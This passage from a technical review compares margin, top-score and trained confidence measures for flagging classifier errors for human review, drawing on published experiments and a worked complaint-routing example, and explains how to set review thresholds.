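Some classifiers return a shortlist of categories instead of flagging the case. In *Comparison of class-selective rejection rules for OCR*, Ha (1997) calls this class-selective rejection, because the classifier rejects only the least likely categories. A decision is correct if the right category is on the list. Longer lists produce fewer errors but leave more work for whoever reads them, so Ha judges a rule by its error rate at a given average list length.

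The best rule keeps every category whose probability exceeds a threshold, or only the most probable category if none does. Adding a category to a list lowers the chance of error by exactly that category's probability, so the office should fill its available places with the highest probabilities, whichever complaints they come from. At a threshold of .25, the list for case A is Housing and Noise, and the list for case B is Housing alone. At .21, the list for case B includes all three departments. Ha tested the rule on handwritten digits, using a neural network to estimate the probabilities, and it outperformed two rules of thumb.

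This rule gives a complaint more than one department when the runner-up's probability, p₂, exceeds the threshold. That probability is also the gain for the two-option reviewer, so it is a better guide than the margin when a flag is meant to offer someone a choice between two departments.

Horiuchi found that Ha's rule can give unnatural results because probabilities must add up to one, as Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012) report in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*. For example, if five departments tied at .20 and the threshold were .25, the rule would list only one of them, although the classifier has no preference among them. Horiuchi's rule instead ends the list at the first wide gap between successive probabilities. The gap between the top two is the margin, so this rule begins with a margin test. With a required gap of .25, case A gets Housing and Noise,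 B gets Housing, and K gets all three.

Horiuchi's lists look more sensible, but they are optimal for a different goal, keeping the probabilities on each list close together. In the five-way tie, Ha's rule still makes the right tradeoff between errors and list length, because each extra department would lower the chance of error by only .20, which the office has decided isn't enough to justify a place on the list.

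### Scores with a shared offset

These results all assume true probabilities, which few classifiers supply. Jiang and colleagues make a case for the margin that doesn't need this assumption. They split each raw score into two parts:

score of category k = b + r_k

Here b is an offset that is the same for every category but changes from case to case, and r_k is the part specific to the category. The leader's score is b + r₁. In the margin the offset cancels:

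(b + r₁) − (b + r₂) = r₁ − r₂

Suppose the office's program counts how many words a letter shares with each department's past letters. Long letters tend to share more words with every department. A long letter might have an offset of 8 and specific parts of 4, 3 and 1, giving scores of 12, 11 and 9. A short letter might have an offset of 1 and specific parts of 4, 1 and 0, giving scores of 5, 2 and 1. If the office flagged the letter with the lower top score, it would choose the short one just because it is short. It should compare margins if it wants to find the long letter, whose top two departments are only 1 point apart.

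Any weighted sum of the scores also cancels the offset b if the weights add up to zero. The leader's score minus the average of the others is one such sum. But cancelling the offset isn't enough to make a good confidence score. When Jiang and colleagues picked out the most confident tenth of cases from their own disease-ranking program, the leader's score minus the average of the others did barely better than the leader's score alone, and both did far worse than the margin.

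This argument favours the margin over the top score for raw scores such as logits, similarities and keyword points, but not for softmax probabilities. Softmax has already removed the shared offset that the margin would cancel, as Jiang and colleagues accept.

The offset may also contain useful information, as the average of the top two logits can. If a letter is about a stray dog, a low offset could be the only sign that none of the three departments fits.

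### LIRICAL and the choice of units

Whether the margin works can depend on the units of the scores. LIRICAL, a program that ranks possible rare diseases from a patient's symptoms and other findings, reports a likelihood ratio and a post-test probability for each disease. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the findings favour the disease, and the post-test probability combines that ratio with a starting probability. The starting probability is the same for every disease and patient, so a fixed formula converts the ratio into the post-test probability, and the diseases keep the same order.

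Jiang and colleagues compared how well the margin and the top score separated LIRICAL's correct first choices from its wrong ones. The margin did better by .056 with likelihood ratios but worse by .281 with post-test probabilities.

Suppose, for example, that the starting odds of every disease are 1 to 10,000. One patient's top two diseases have likelihood ratios of 10⁸ and 10⁶, which give probabilities of .9999 and .9901 and a margin of .0098. (Each disease has its own probability, and they need not add up to 1.) Another patient's top two have ratios of 10¹² and 10⁷. This patient's top disease leads by a factor of 100,000 instead of 100, but both probabilities are so close to 1 that the margin is only .0010. In LIRICAL's real output, some ratios exceeded 10²⁹. The leading probability was at the top of its range for about 80% of patients, and the computed difference between the top two was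 zero for 28%. Ranking patients by their top score gave almost exactly the same order whether the score was a ratio or a probability, because a higher ratio always gives a higher probability.

### Two offices with identical scores

An office can't tell from its scores alone whether the margin would work better than the top score for flagging cases. Jiang and colleagues prove this by constructing two situations.

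Let U and V be independent random numbers, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For each case, the top score is U and the runner-up's is U − V, so the margin is V and is independent of the top score. Suppose two offices have classifiers that produce scores this way, and each office flags the lower half of its cases.

| | The classifier is right when | Accuracy on unflagged cases, by margin | Accuracy on unflagged cases, by top score |
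|---|---|---|---|
| East office | the margin is above ½ | 100% | 50% |
| West office | the top score is above ½ | 50% | 100% |

Both classifiers are right half the time, and both offices see the same distribution of scores. Any statistic the offices calculate from the scores alone will be the same in both places, so they can't use it to tell that the margin is the better choice in the east and the top score in the west.

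The proof doesn't conflict with Chow's rule, which uses true probabilities and so makes an extra assumption about how often each score is right. Either office can still compare the two scores on cases with known answers.

### Likelihood-ratio rules

An office can also use known answers to estimate the chance of error directly. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) treat flagging as a choice between two hypotheses, that the classifier is right about a case or that it is wrong. Under the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best way to choose is to rank cases by a likelihood ratio, which is how common such cases are among the classifier's right decisions divided by how common they are among its wrong ones. For any given share of right decisions that the office flags unnecessarily, this ranking lets the fewest wrong decisions through.

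For example, suppose complaints about boilers at night make up 6% of the classifier's right decisions and 12% of its wrong ones, so their likelihood ratio is .5. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, its overall odds of being right are 4 to 1. Multiplying by .5 gives odds of 2 to 1 for these complaints, or a chance of about 67%. Every complaint's likelihood ratio is multiplied by the same overall odds, so ranking by the likelihood ratio is the same as ranking by the chance of being right. The best ranking is therefore the one Chow's rule uses.

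Heng and Soh then ask when the usual confidence scores produce this ranking. The top score does if it equals the chance of being right for every individual case. Ordinary calibration is a weaker condition because it only requires the two to match on average. A classifier might correctly classify 60% of all complaints with a top score of .60, but 50% of those with one strong rival class and 70% of those with several weak ones. The margin would then add information that the top score lacks.

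For the logit margin, they need a further condition. The ratio of the top two probabilities can be written as

p₁ / p₂ = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] × (1 + L / p₂)

where L is the combined probability of all the categories below second place. The first factor is the odds that the leader is right, which is what the office wants. The second factor is a distortion. In case A it is 1.03, so the ratio of 1.54 is close to the true odds of 1.50. In case B it is 1.96, and the ratio of 2.39 is nearly double the true odds of 1.22. If L is tiny compared with p₂ in every case, the logit margin gives almost the best ranking. A distortion of the same size in every case would do no harm either, because it wouldn't change the order.

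Heng and Soh support the condition by citing image classifiers that nearly always have the right answer among their top five. This is weak support, because a classifier could achieve that while spreading its probability evenly over second to fifth place, which would make L three times p₂. An office can check the condition better by calculating L/p₂ for its own complaints, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. But this check only shows whether the margin and the top score will rank cases alike, not which is better when they differ.

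The paper also proposes scores that don't rely on class probabilities. One compares a new case's distance to similar cases that the classifier got right with its distance to similar cases that it got wrong, and flags the new case if the mistakes are relatively close. Heng and Soh prove that ranking cases by this score approaches the best ranking as the number of examples of both kinds grows without limit. But a good classifier makes few mistakes on its training data, so examples of wrong decisions may be scarce.

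### Whether errors lie near the boundaries

A decision boundary is the set of points where two categories tie for first place. Margins are small near boundaries, so margin flags work well if the errors are there too. Liang and colleagues explore this with the four clusters described earlier, where the axes are the boundaries. The clusters are Gaussian, meaning that points scatter around each centre in a bell-shaped pattern. Each cluster is centred one unit from the origin, midway between the axes, and has a variance of .15 in each direction. The best possible classifier assigns each point to the cluster centred in the same quarter of the plane.

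The clusters have known formulas, so we can calculate the true chance of error at any point. The table gives this chance for four points, along with each point's distance to the nearest boundary, which is proportional to the logit margin here. The top score comes from applying softmax directly to the classifier's logits.

| Point | Distance to nearest boundary | Top score | True chance of error |
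|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | .40 | 50% |
| (.1, 1) | .10 | .43 | 28% |
| (.15, .15) | .15 | .31 | 35% |
| (.3, .3) | .30 | .37 | 11% |

The top score does badly. It ranks the point (.3, .3), where the classifier is right 89% of the time, as less trustworthy than (0, 1), where the decision is a coin toss. The margin ranks this pair correctly. Its only mistake in the table is to rank (.1, 1) as less trustworthy than (.15, .15), although the second point is close to two boundaries and has the higher chance of error. This is the same problem as with cases A and B, but it has little effect on the overall results because such points are rare. About 4% of all points lie within .1 of a given axis, but only about .2% lie within .1 of both.

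This comparison puts the top score at an avoidable disadvantage. Multiplying the logits by 1/0.15, or about 6.7, turns the softmax outputs into the true probabilities, and the top score then gives the best possible ranking. Liang and colleagues tried multipliers only up to 4, although they also plotted the result for the true probabilities. Their example shows that the margin is a safe choice when the scale of the logits is wrong or unknown, but not that it beats a top score computed on the right scale.

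Liang and colleagues also moved the points at random to simulate a change in the data after training. With shifts of up to .5 in each direction, most misclassified points stayed close to a boundary, and the margin still did better than the softmax scores. With shifts of up to 2, the margin lost its advantage at high coverage. Each cluster's centre is only .71 from the boundaries, so a shift of 2 can move a typical point far into another category's region, where its margin is large. Liang and colleagues reply that nobody would deploy a classifier that performed so badly. That is reasonable for the classifier as a whole, but a classifier with good average accuracy could still make errors with large margins on one kind of case.

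The margin has another advantage in this example. When they flagged 20% of the points by margin, every remaining point was some distance from a boundary, so a small change to it couldn't alter the decision. The other scores left some points right beside a boundary unflagged. If the office wants decisions that wouldn't change if the same letter were worded slightly differently, this is a reason to use the margin even where another score finds more errors.

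### The Tsybakov margin condition

Statisticians have a standard way to describe how many cases lie near a boundary, named after Alexandre Tsybakov. The Tsybakov margin condition requires that, for every t above 0,

share of cases with a true margin between 0 and t ≤ C × t^α

The true margin is the difference between the two highest true probabilities, and C and α are constants. A larger α means fewer close cases. With C = 1, at most 10% of cases can have a true margin of .1 or less if α = 1, and at most 1% if α = 2.

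The condition limits the number of close cases but doesn't require errors to be among them. Even a classifier that always picks the most probable category makes errors at every margin below 1. With two categories and a true margin of .8, the top category is wrong 10% of the time. No classifier with the same information can avoid these errors. Avoidable errors happen when the classifier's scores are slightly off and it picks a category that isn't the most probable one.

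Avoidable errors lie near the boundaries if the scores are roughly right. Suppose every score is within δ of the true probability. The classifier can put the wrong category first only if that category's true probability is within 2δ of the highest. The margin it reports is then also at most 2δ, so flagging every reported margin up to 2δ catches all the avoidable errors. If the scores are accurate to within .05, the office needs a threshold of .10. Under the Tsybakov condition with C = 1 and α = 1, avoidable errors can then affect at most 10% of cases. In each of those cases, the wrong choice raises the chance of error by at most .10, so avoidable errors add at most one percentage point to the error rate.

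This is probably the best theoretical argument for the margin, because it applies with any number of categories and doesn't require exact probabilities. The top score alone offers no such guarantee, since when it is .55, the second score could be .45 or .05. But the argument requires every score to be close to the true probability, even in unusual cases. The classifier got case G wrong with a reported margin of .63. Either that error was unavoidable, or at least one of the scores was off by more than .3.

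## How well the margin picks out errors in experiments

Only experiments can show whether real classifiers make their mistakes at small margins. A fair experiment keeps the classifier and its decisions fixed and changes only the confidence score. Otherwise, a score could look good because its classifier makes mistakes that are easy to detect. The results vary widely. In one test, the average error rate among the most confident decisions was 20 times lower with the logit margin than with the top score. In another, the margin ranked last among the five scores that needed no training.

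### Right–wrong pairs and the most confident tenth

Many of these tests report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If each right decision is paired with each wrong one, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right decision has the higher confidence score. A useless score has an AUROC of about .50, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. The ten complaints in the first section include seven right decisions and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. The margin orders 17 of them correctly, for an AUROC of .81, and the top score orders 16 correctly, for an AUROC of .76. The difference comes from complaints A and B, because the margin is higher for B, which was right, than for A, which was wrong, and the top score is not.

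Other tests measure accuracy among the most confident 10% of cases. The classifier's overall accuracy limits this figure, because ranking cases by confidence doesn't correct any answers. If a classifier is right in 4% of cases, even a perfect ranking makes the most confident 10% only 40% accurate. Jiang and colleagues recommend checking this limit first.

### Three scores on the same photographs

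Kuboyama ranked the decisions of trained image classifiers by top score, entropy and probability margin. The test images came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, with 10,000 test images each. Kuboyama compared the rankings by generalized risk (unflagged mistakes as a share of all cases), averaged over every coverage level. Two networks were tested on both collections, and each of the three scores gave the lowest average risk in at least one of the four comparisons.

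Three more network designs brought the total to ten comparisons. Kuboyama mainly studied how many known answers it takes to identify the best score, and the paper doesn't list which score won each comparison or by how much. Even someone who chose the most useful answers with hindsight would need 34% to 67% of all the answers to identify the best score. In practice, finding a score guaranteed to be within .0005 of the best took 50% to 67% of the answers. Averaged over coverage levels, that tolerance amounts to five extra unflagged mistakes per 10,000 images.

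These guarantees hold whatever the unread answers are, so an office that accepted a statistical estimate would need to read fewer. The four original comparisons are enough to show that none of the three scores is always best for ordinary image classifiers.

### Patients with very rare diseases

The margin did much better in a medical test. Exomiser is a program that ranks the genes that could explain a patient's condition. Jiang and colleagues ran it on 939 patients with ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than 10 people per million. They gave it only the patients' signs and symptoms, not the genetic data it can also use. Its first choice was right for 13.3% of all patients. Among the 10% with the largest margins, it was right for 29.0%, with an uncertainty interval from 17.7% to 42.7%.

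The top score didn't help here, because so many patients shared the same high score that the most confident 10% fell inside a single group of ties. The accuracy of that 10% was between 0% and 4.3%, depending on how the ties are broken, which is worse than choosing patients at random. Jiang and colleagues limit this result to Exomiser without genetic data, which would normally help to break the ties. The margin more than doubled the accuracy, but about seven in ten of the selected answers were still wrong. A specialist could use it to decide where to look first, but not to accept answers automatically.

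Jiang and colleagues also built their own program, which compares a patient's findings with the profiles of 8,553 diseases. It was right for 25.4% of 4,780 patients with ultra-rare diseases. They could see every score it produced, so they tried subtracting different quantities from the top score.

| Confidence score | Accuracy among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|
| Leader's raw score | 45.8% |
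| Leader minus the median disease | 47.1% |
| Leader minus the average disease | 47.9% |
| Leader minus the 100th disease | 62.3% |
| Leader minus the 10th disease | 74.1% |
| Leader minus the runner-up (the margin) | 81.0% |
| Entropy, after softmax | 81.4% |

The raw score did badly because it mostly reflected how many of a patient's findings matched the disease profile, and patients with more recorded findings got higher scores. This is the shared offset from the previous section. Correcting for the number and type of findings raised the accuracy to 70.7% at most. Subtracting a close rival's score worked better, and the closer the rival, the better it worked. Most of the 8,553 diseases are irrelevant to a given patient, so their average score is a poor measure of how strong the competition is.

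Jiang and colleagues then subtracted an estimate of the offset that used all the diseases but gave most weight to the leading ones. This raised the accuracy from 45.8% to 80.3%, almost the same as the margin. The calculation is equivalent to ranking patients by their top softmax score at a chosen temperature, so the top score could nearly match the margin in this program if the temperature was right. Unlike the margin, though, this method required choosing a temperature. They picked the best one, 3, after seeing the results, and other temperatures gave accuracies as low as 34.9%.

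The absolute accuracy figures are less certain than the comparison between them. The same curator created nearly all the patient records and wrote many of the disease profiles, which may have given the program an unfair advantage. The results above leave out findings that only the patient's own source publication supported. When Jiang and colleagues left out every finding that the publication supported, even if other sources supported it too, overall accuracy fell to 5.2%, and accuracy in the most confident 10% fell to 12.3%. Selecting cases by margin still more than doubled accuracy, but a clinic shouldn't expect to reach 81%.

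### ImageNet, wildlife cameras and product reviews

Earlier tests by Liang and colleagues also found both large gains and near ties. They compared the logit margin with the softmax top score on three kinds of data:

- ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with four different networks
- iWildCam, which has photographs from wildlife cameras in 178 categories
- Amazon product reviews, which the classifier sorted into five ratings

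The table gives the average selective risk, first over coverage levels up to 10% and then over all coverage levels. Lower is better.

| Data and network | Top score, up to 10% | Logit margin, up to 10% | Top score, all levels | Logit margin, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, EVA | 3.20% | 0.16% | 3.38% | 2.39% |
| ImageNet, ConvNext | 2.26% | 0.10% | 3.66% | 3.02% |
| ImageNet, ResNext | 2.28% | 0.12% | 4.11% | 3.17% |
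| ImageNet, VOLO | 1.31% | 0.31% | 3.72% | 3.44% |
| iWildCam, FLYP | 1.45% | 1.63% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Amazon, LISA | 1.14% | 1.11% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

On ImageNet, the logit margin and the top score differ most among the most confident decisions. With EVA, ranking by top score gave an average risk of 3.20% up to 10% coverage but 2.36% up to 50%. The photographs with the highest top scores were wrong more often than those slightly further down, when they should have been wrong less often. The margin didn't have this problem. It also did better when Liang and colleagues added photographs with blur, noise and other damage, with a risk up to 10% coverage of 0.24%, compared with 4.52% for the top score.

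The margin and the top class score performed almost equally well on iWildCam and Amazon. When Liang and colleagues added photographs from new camera locations to iWildCam, the top score had the lower average risk up to 10% coverage (1.38% against 1.84%), but the margin had the lower average risk up to 50% coverage (3.21% against 3.61%).

### Why the gain was large only on ImageNet

One possible reason is the number of categories. Suppose a classifier scores two photographs against 1,000 categories. In photograph P, all 999 other categories trail the top one by 9 logits. In photograph Q, the runner-up trails by only 2.5 logits and the other 998 trail by 12. Softmax gives P a top score of .89 and Q a top score of .92, so P looks less trustworthy even though no other category comes close to its top one. Each of the other categories in P has a probability of about .0001, but together they add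 up to .11.

With only five categories, the same gaps would give P a top score above .99 and Q a top score of .92. Many low-scoring classes can therefore distort the top score on ImageNet in a way that five product ratings cannot.

The number of categories can't be the whole explanation, though. Liang and colleagues also trained another network on ImageNet to test a different kind of confidence score, and with that network the top score and the margin performed about equally well on the same 1,000 categories. The top score's worse performance in the other four networks must have depended partly on the networks themselves.

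The most likely cause is the scale of the logits. Doubling the logits raises P's top score to .99998 and Q's to .993, which reverses their order, as it did with cases A and B. Different training methods can leave a network's logits on different scales, and Liang and colleagues used each network's logits without rescaling them. Their results therefore don't show how much of the margin's gain would remain after temperature scaling. In the rare-disease program, a well-chosen temperature removed nearly all of the gain, but in Rabanser and Papernot's tests temperature scaling made little difference.

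### Confidence scores that learn from past mistakes

The margin uses only the classifier's outputs. Developers can instead train a second model to recognise the classifier's mistakes. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *TCP_α* for a network that identifies which of 12 ragas, or melodic frameworks, a 30-second clip of Indian classical music uses. They left the classifier unchanged and added a small network, called a confidence head, that computes a confidence score from the classifier's internal features.

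The second column below shows how many mistakes go unflagged at the threshold that leaves 95% of the right decisions unflagged.

| Confidence score | Mistakes left unflagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability margin | 43.0% | .825 |
| Top score | 42.3% | .836 |
| Entropy | 41.0% | .845 |
| Energy | 37.5% | .863 |
| Confidence head, ordinary training | 53.7% | .913 |
| Confidence head, balanced training | 1.6% | .995 |

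Energy combines all the logits without turning them into probabilities, so it keeps the shared offset. The fifth score that needed no training averaged 50 runs of the classifier with parts of it randomly switched off, and it had an AUROC of .847. The margin was the worst of the five, though only slightly behind the top score.

The confidence head's success depended heavily on how Singh and colleagues trained it. They first had to choose a target output for each case. An older method divides the probability of the correct category by that of the highest-scoring category. This gives 1 for every right decision, but it can also give nearly 1 for a mistake. In case J, Housing led Noise by .49 to .46. If Noise was the correct department, the older method would train the head to output .46/.49, or .94, for a wrong decision.

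Singh and colleagues enlarge the denominator for mistakes:

target for a mistake = p* / (p₁ + p* + α)

Here p* is the probability of the correct category, and α is a constant set to 1 divided by the number of categories. For case J the target becomes .46/(.49 + .46 + .33), or .36. Every mistake now has a target below one half, and correct decisions keep a target of 1.

The other change was to train the head on more mistakes. The classifier was right about eight times as often as it was wrong, so an ordinary batch contained few mistakes. In balanced training, 20 of the 64 examples in each batch were mistakes. This reduced the share of mistakes left unflagged from 53.7% to 1.6%. But Singh and colleagues chose that ratio after trying seven on the same music collection, and the two nearest ratios left 7.5% and 10.6% unflagged. The true figure is probably somewhat above 1.6%, though still far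 below the margin's 43.0%.

The head lost its advantage on a different collection of recordings, where its AUROC without further training fell to .626, compared with .806 for the top score. After training on 5% of the new collection's labelled examples, the head reached .982. A trained score can therefore work very well if someone keeps supplying labelled examples, but it can do worse than a simple score when the recordings change.

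Other trained scores have had mixed results even without such a change. Kuboyama trained models to predict a classifier's mistakes on nine two-category datasets, where the margin and the top score rank cases identically. The classifier's own score did better in 35 of the 54 comparisons, the trained model did better in 17, and two were ties. Liang and colleagues tested a network that learns when to abstain while it learns to classify. Its score was about as good as the logit margin on CIFAR-10 but worse on ImageNet.

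### Language models as classifiers

Researchers have compared several confidence scores for language models, but most of the results concern the model's confidence in one answer, not its margin over the second-best answer. For example, *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) asks a model for the probability that its chosen label is correct, which gives a top score but no margin. The paper's other method counts the labels over repeated answers, so a margin can be calculated from the counts.

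A practical problem with stated confidence is that models keep repeating the same few numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), the five most common values made up 92% of all stated confidences. In an extreme case among Jiang and colleagues' models for diagnosing rare diseases, a small Llama model gave so many patients the same confidence that the most confident group it could separate contained 92% of them. The model was right for 5% of that group, compared with 4.6% of all patients. A Qwen model could separate a group containing 16% of patients and was right for 18% of that group, compared with 4.2% of all patients.

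*Evaluation Pitfalls* reduces the repetition by using the probabilities behind the digits. When a model writes "95", it has also assigned probabilities to other digits it could have written. Including these makes the score more finely graded, so that the five most common values make up only 1% of the total. The new score's AUROC was 0.9 points higher than that of ordinary stated confidence and 4.7 points higher than that of the label tokens' probability. It also raised the average accuracy of unflagged cases by 2.3 points over stated confidence and 1.3 points over label tokens.

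These differences imply that which of the two older scores is better depends on the measure. Stated confidence was 3.8 points better than label tokens by AUROC, but 1 point worse by average accuracy. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds the same kind of reversal even when the answers are identical. It also lists earlier studies with conflicting results. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, while Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better for less common questions. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that agreement between repeated answers was better than stated confidence.

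*Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) uses the margin between a language model's top two predictions, alongside stated confidence and two other scores, to decide when the model should write out its reasoning before answering. This differs from finding mistakes, because reasoning won't fix every wrong answer.

The lack of separate results for the margin doesn't matter when there are only two labels and their probabilities add up to one, because a test of the top score is then also a test of the margin. Developers often use language models with two labels, to judge which of two answers is better or whether a text is acceptable. An office with three departments can't rely on this and would have to compare the top score and the margin on its own complaints.

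### The same ranking in fourteen units

A controlled experiment by Jiang and colleagues helps explain why the margin clearly outperforms the top score in some tests but not in others. They used a program that matches medical terms in scientific articles to entries in a reference list. For each of 12,741 terms, the program scored the possible entries by cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. The top score had an AUROC of .822 and the margin had .796, a difference that could be due to chance.

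They then expressed the same ranking in 13 other units, without changing which entry came first for any term. In five of these versions, they added a random number to all of a term's scores, with a different number for each term. The margin's AUROC stayed at .796 in all five, because the added number cancels. The AUROC of the leader's score fell from .773 with the smallest random numbers to .531 with the largest, which is hardly better than guessing. The margin had been level with the leader's score and ended far ahead only because the leader's score got worse.

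The same thing happened with a real scoring method. Before running the test, Jiang and colleagues predicted that the margin would do better if they replaced cosine similarity with BM25, a method that adds up points for shared words and has no fixed maximum. It did, with an AUROC of .793 compared with .743 for the leader's score. The margin also had the higher AUROC, .836 to .764, in a test that matched scientific claims to research abstracts, where the scores again had no common scale across cases.

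The margin can therefore beat another score by a lot mainly because that score is poor. That fits the ImageNet results, where the top score probably suffered from badly scaled logits, and the near ties on iWildCam and Amazon, where it didn't. It also explains why the margin has no general advantage over scores that keep the offset. Energy was the best untrained score for the music clips but the worst on iWildCam, where its average risk was 35.2% over coverages up to 10%, compared with 1.63% for the logit margin. This is probably because the offset was informative in the music classifier but misleading in the wildlife one.

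The margin is a better starting point than the top score when an office's program produces raw scores with no common scale. If the program produces softmax probabilities for a few departments, the choice between them will probably matter little, and the office may gain more from correcting the temperature or training a confidence head on complaints with known answers.

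## How to choose the threshold

An office has to decide how small the margin must be before it flags a complaint. It can base this threshold on the costs of errors and reviews, the number of reviews its staff can do, or the error rate it will accept. These approaches need different information and can give very different thresholds.

### From the costs of errors and reviews

Suppose a misdirected complaint costs the office 20 and a review costs 2. Then c = 2/20 = .1, so under Chow's rule the office should flag any complaint with more than a 10% chance of error. With two departments, that means flagging complaints whose margin is below 1 − 2c = .8. With three departments, the cut-off depends on the third department's probability, but it always lies between .80 and .85.

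This calculation needs no labelled cases (cases with known answers), but the class scores must be close to true probabilities. An office with labelled cases can avoid this requirement by adding up the costs at every threshold and choosing the threshold with the lowest total. Sousa and Cardoso (2018), in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, minimise c × R + E, where R is the share of cases sent for review and E is the share misclassified. The table shows the same sum for the ten complaints from the first section, assuming the reviewer is always right.

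| Complaints flagged | Mistakes left | Total cost if an error costs 20 | Total cost if an error costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 60 | 15 |
| J | 2 | 42 | 12 |
| J, I, A | 1 | 26 | 11 |
| J, I, A, B, H, G | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| all ten | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If an error costs 20, the cheapest threshold is about .70, which flags six of the ten complaints. If an error costs 5, the cheapest threshold is about .25, which flags three. Ten complaints are far too few for a real decision, since the higher threshold depends entirely on case G.

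Some errors also cost more than others. Suppose the office sorts complaints into urgent and routine. Missing an urgent one costs 20, treating a routine one as urgent costs 5, and a review still costs 2. The office should accept "routine" without review only if the chance that the complaint is urgent is below 2/20, or 10%. It should accept "urgent" without review only if the chance that the complaint is routine is below 2/5, or 40%. The margin threshold is therefore .8 when "routine" leads and .2 when "urgent" leads. *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* derives a rule for two categories from such costs without assuming that the scores are true probabilities. The rule uses the classifier's ROC curve, which shows the false alarm rate for each share of urgent cases caught.

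*A Method for Improving Classification Reliability of Multi-layer Perceptrons* (De Stefano and Tortorella, 1995) presents a more general way to choose the threshold. The user defines a performance function P of the shares of cases that the classifier gets right, gets wrong and rejects, and the best threshold maximises P. The cost sum above is a simple example. The method works with any neural classifier, but someone still has to decide how bad an error is compared with a review.

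### From the number of reviews available

Many offices can't quantify the harm from an error but know how many reviewers they have. Suppose the classifier handles 1,000 complaints a day and the reviewers can read 120. The office collects the margins from the last few weeks and finds the 12th percentile, the value with 12% of the margins below it. If that value is .35, the office flags every complaint with a margin below .35. This method needs no labelled cases or calibrated scores, but it doesn't estimate how many errors remain.

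Ties can prevent a threshold from flagging the intended number of complaints, especially when margins are based on votes. If 90 complaints a day have margins below .20 and another 60 have margins of exactly .20, no threshold will flag exactly 120. Franc and colleagues show that the best strategy may need to choose at random whether to flag a case at the threshold. Here the office would flag all 90 complaints below .20 and flag each tied complaint with probability one half.

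The daily number of flags also varies by chance. With a threshold at the 12th percentile, its standard deviation is about 10, so it will exceed 120 on almost half of all days. A threshold at the 10th percentile reduces that to about two days in a hundred. If decisions can wait until the evening, the office doesn't need a threshold, because the reviewers can take the 120 complaints with the smallest margins.

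A threshold set by review capacity still implies how much an error costs relative to a review. With two departments and scores that are true probabilities, a margin of .35 means a 32.5% chance of error. If the office stops reviewing at that margin, it acts as if an error costs about three times as much as a review. If an error actually costs ten times as much, hiring more reviewers would pay for itself.

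### Two thresholds and diminishing returns

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Murić and Minton, 2026) studies how to use a fixed review budget when there are two categories, positive and negative. The classifier gives each case a probability of being positive. The system automatically labels the case negative if that probability is below a lower threshold and positive if it is above an upper threshold. A person reviews the cases in between.

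If the goal is accuracy and only some cases can be reviewed, the best ones to review are those with probabilities closest to .5. A margin threshold selects these cases. For example, flagging margins below .4 means reviewing probabilities between .3 and .7. If the goal is a high F1 score, which combines the share of positive decisions that are right (precision) with the share of actual positives found (recall), the best cut-off between positive and negative is half the highest achievable F1. If that F1 is .80, the cut-off is .40, so the most useful cases to review are no longer centred on .5, and a plain margin threshold would flag some of the wrong ones.

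Murić and Minton simulated 10,000 cases with half the scores concentrated near 0 and half near 1, and tried 900 pairs of thresholds. Reviewing 20% of the cases gave an F1 of about .93 at best, and further reviews helped less and less. From the same distribution of scores, we calculate that the classifier would make about 118 mistakes in 1,000 cases. The 200 cases closest to .5 contain 47 of them, the next 200 contain 30, and the remaining groups of 200 contain 21, 14 and 6.

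Returns diminish in the simulation because it treats the scores as true probabilities and the reviewers as perfect, so each further review goes to a case that is less likely to be wrong. Real scores may not behave this way. In the ten complaints, the fourth and fifth reviews find nothing, but the sixth finds G. An office should therefore plot its own curve from labelled cases before deciding that more reviewers wouldn't help.

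### Whether a target is possible

An office may instead start from a target, such as 95% accuracy on the complaints that the classifier decides alone. It should first check the target against the limit that overall accuracy sets. Suppose the classifier is right on a share p of all cases and coverage is c (no longer the cost of a review). The unflagged cases can't include more right answers than exist in total, so

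accuracy on unflagged cases ≤ min(1, p/c)

If the classifier is right 85% of the time and the office wants 95% coverage, accuracy on the unflagged complaints can't exceed .85/.95, or 89%. If the office wants 95% accuracy on those complaints instead, coverage can't exceed 89%. Recalibrating the scores or replacing the margin with another confidence score can't raise these limits.

Jiang and colleagues used this check on language models that diagnose ultra-rare diseases. Eight small models were right for at most 4.6% of patients, so none could exceed 46% accuracy at 10% coverage. A much larger model, tested in three configurations, was right for 15.8% to 22.4% of patients, so the formula sets no limit below 100% for it. The limit also rises if the system offers a shortlist. When only the first diagnosis counts, the check rules out 50% accuracy at 10% coverage for all eight small models, but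 it rules this out for only four of them when the right diagnosis can be anywhere in the top five.

A classifier that passes the check may still miss the target. Llama-3.1-8B was right for 4.6% of patients, so a perfect ranking would have been 100% accurate at 2% to 3% coverage. Ranking patients by the model's stated confidence gave about 11% accuracy at that coverage.

### A target error rate with a guarantee

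The simplest way to meet a target is to find the lowest threshold at which the labelled cases meet it. This tends to be too optimistic, because the threshold the office picks may do well on those cases partly by chance. A safer method calculates an upper bound on the true error rate and requires the bound to meet the target.

The usual upper bound on the error rate is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the highest error rate still reasonably consistent with the mistakes observed. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no mistakes in 59 cases would be .95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. An office that checks 59 unflagged complaints and finds no mistakes can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, and 59 is the smallest sample that supports this claim.

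In this invented example, the office has 1,000 labelled complaints and wants an error rate of at most 5%. It will usually want to try several thresholds, and each attempt is another chance to approve, by luck, one that misses this target. One solution is to test the thresholds in an order fixed in advance, starting with the strictest, and stop at the first failure. The chance of approving a threshold that misses the target then stays at 5%, however many thresholds are listed.

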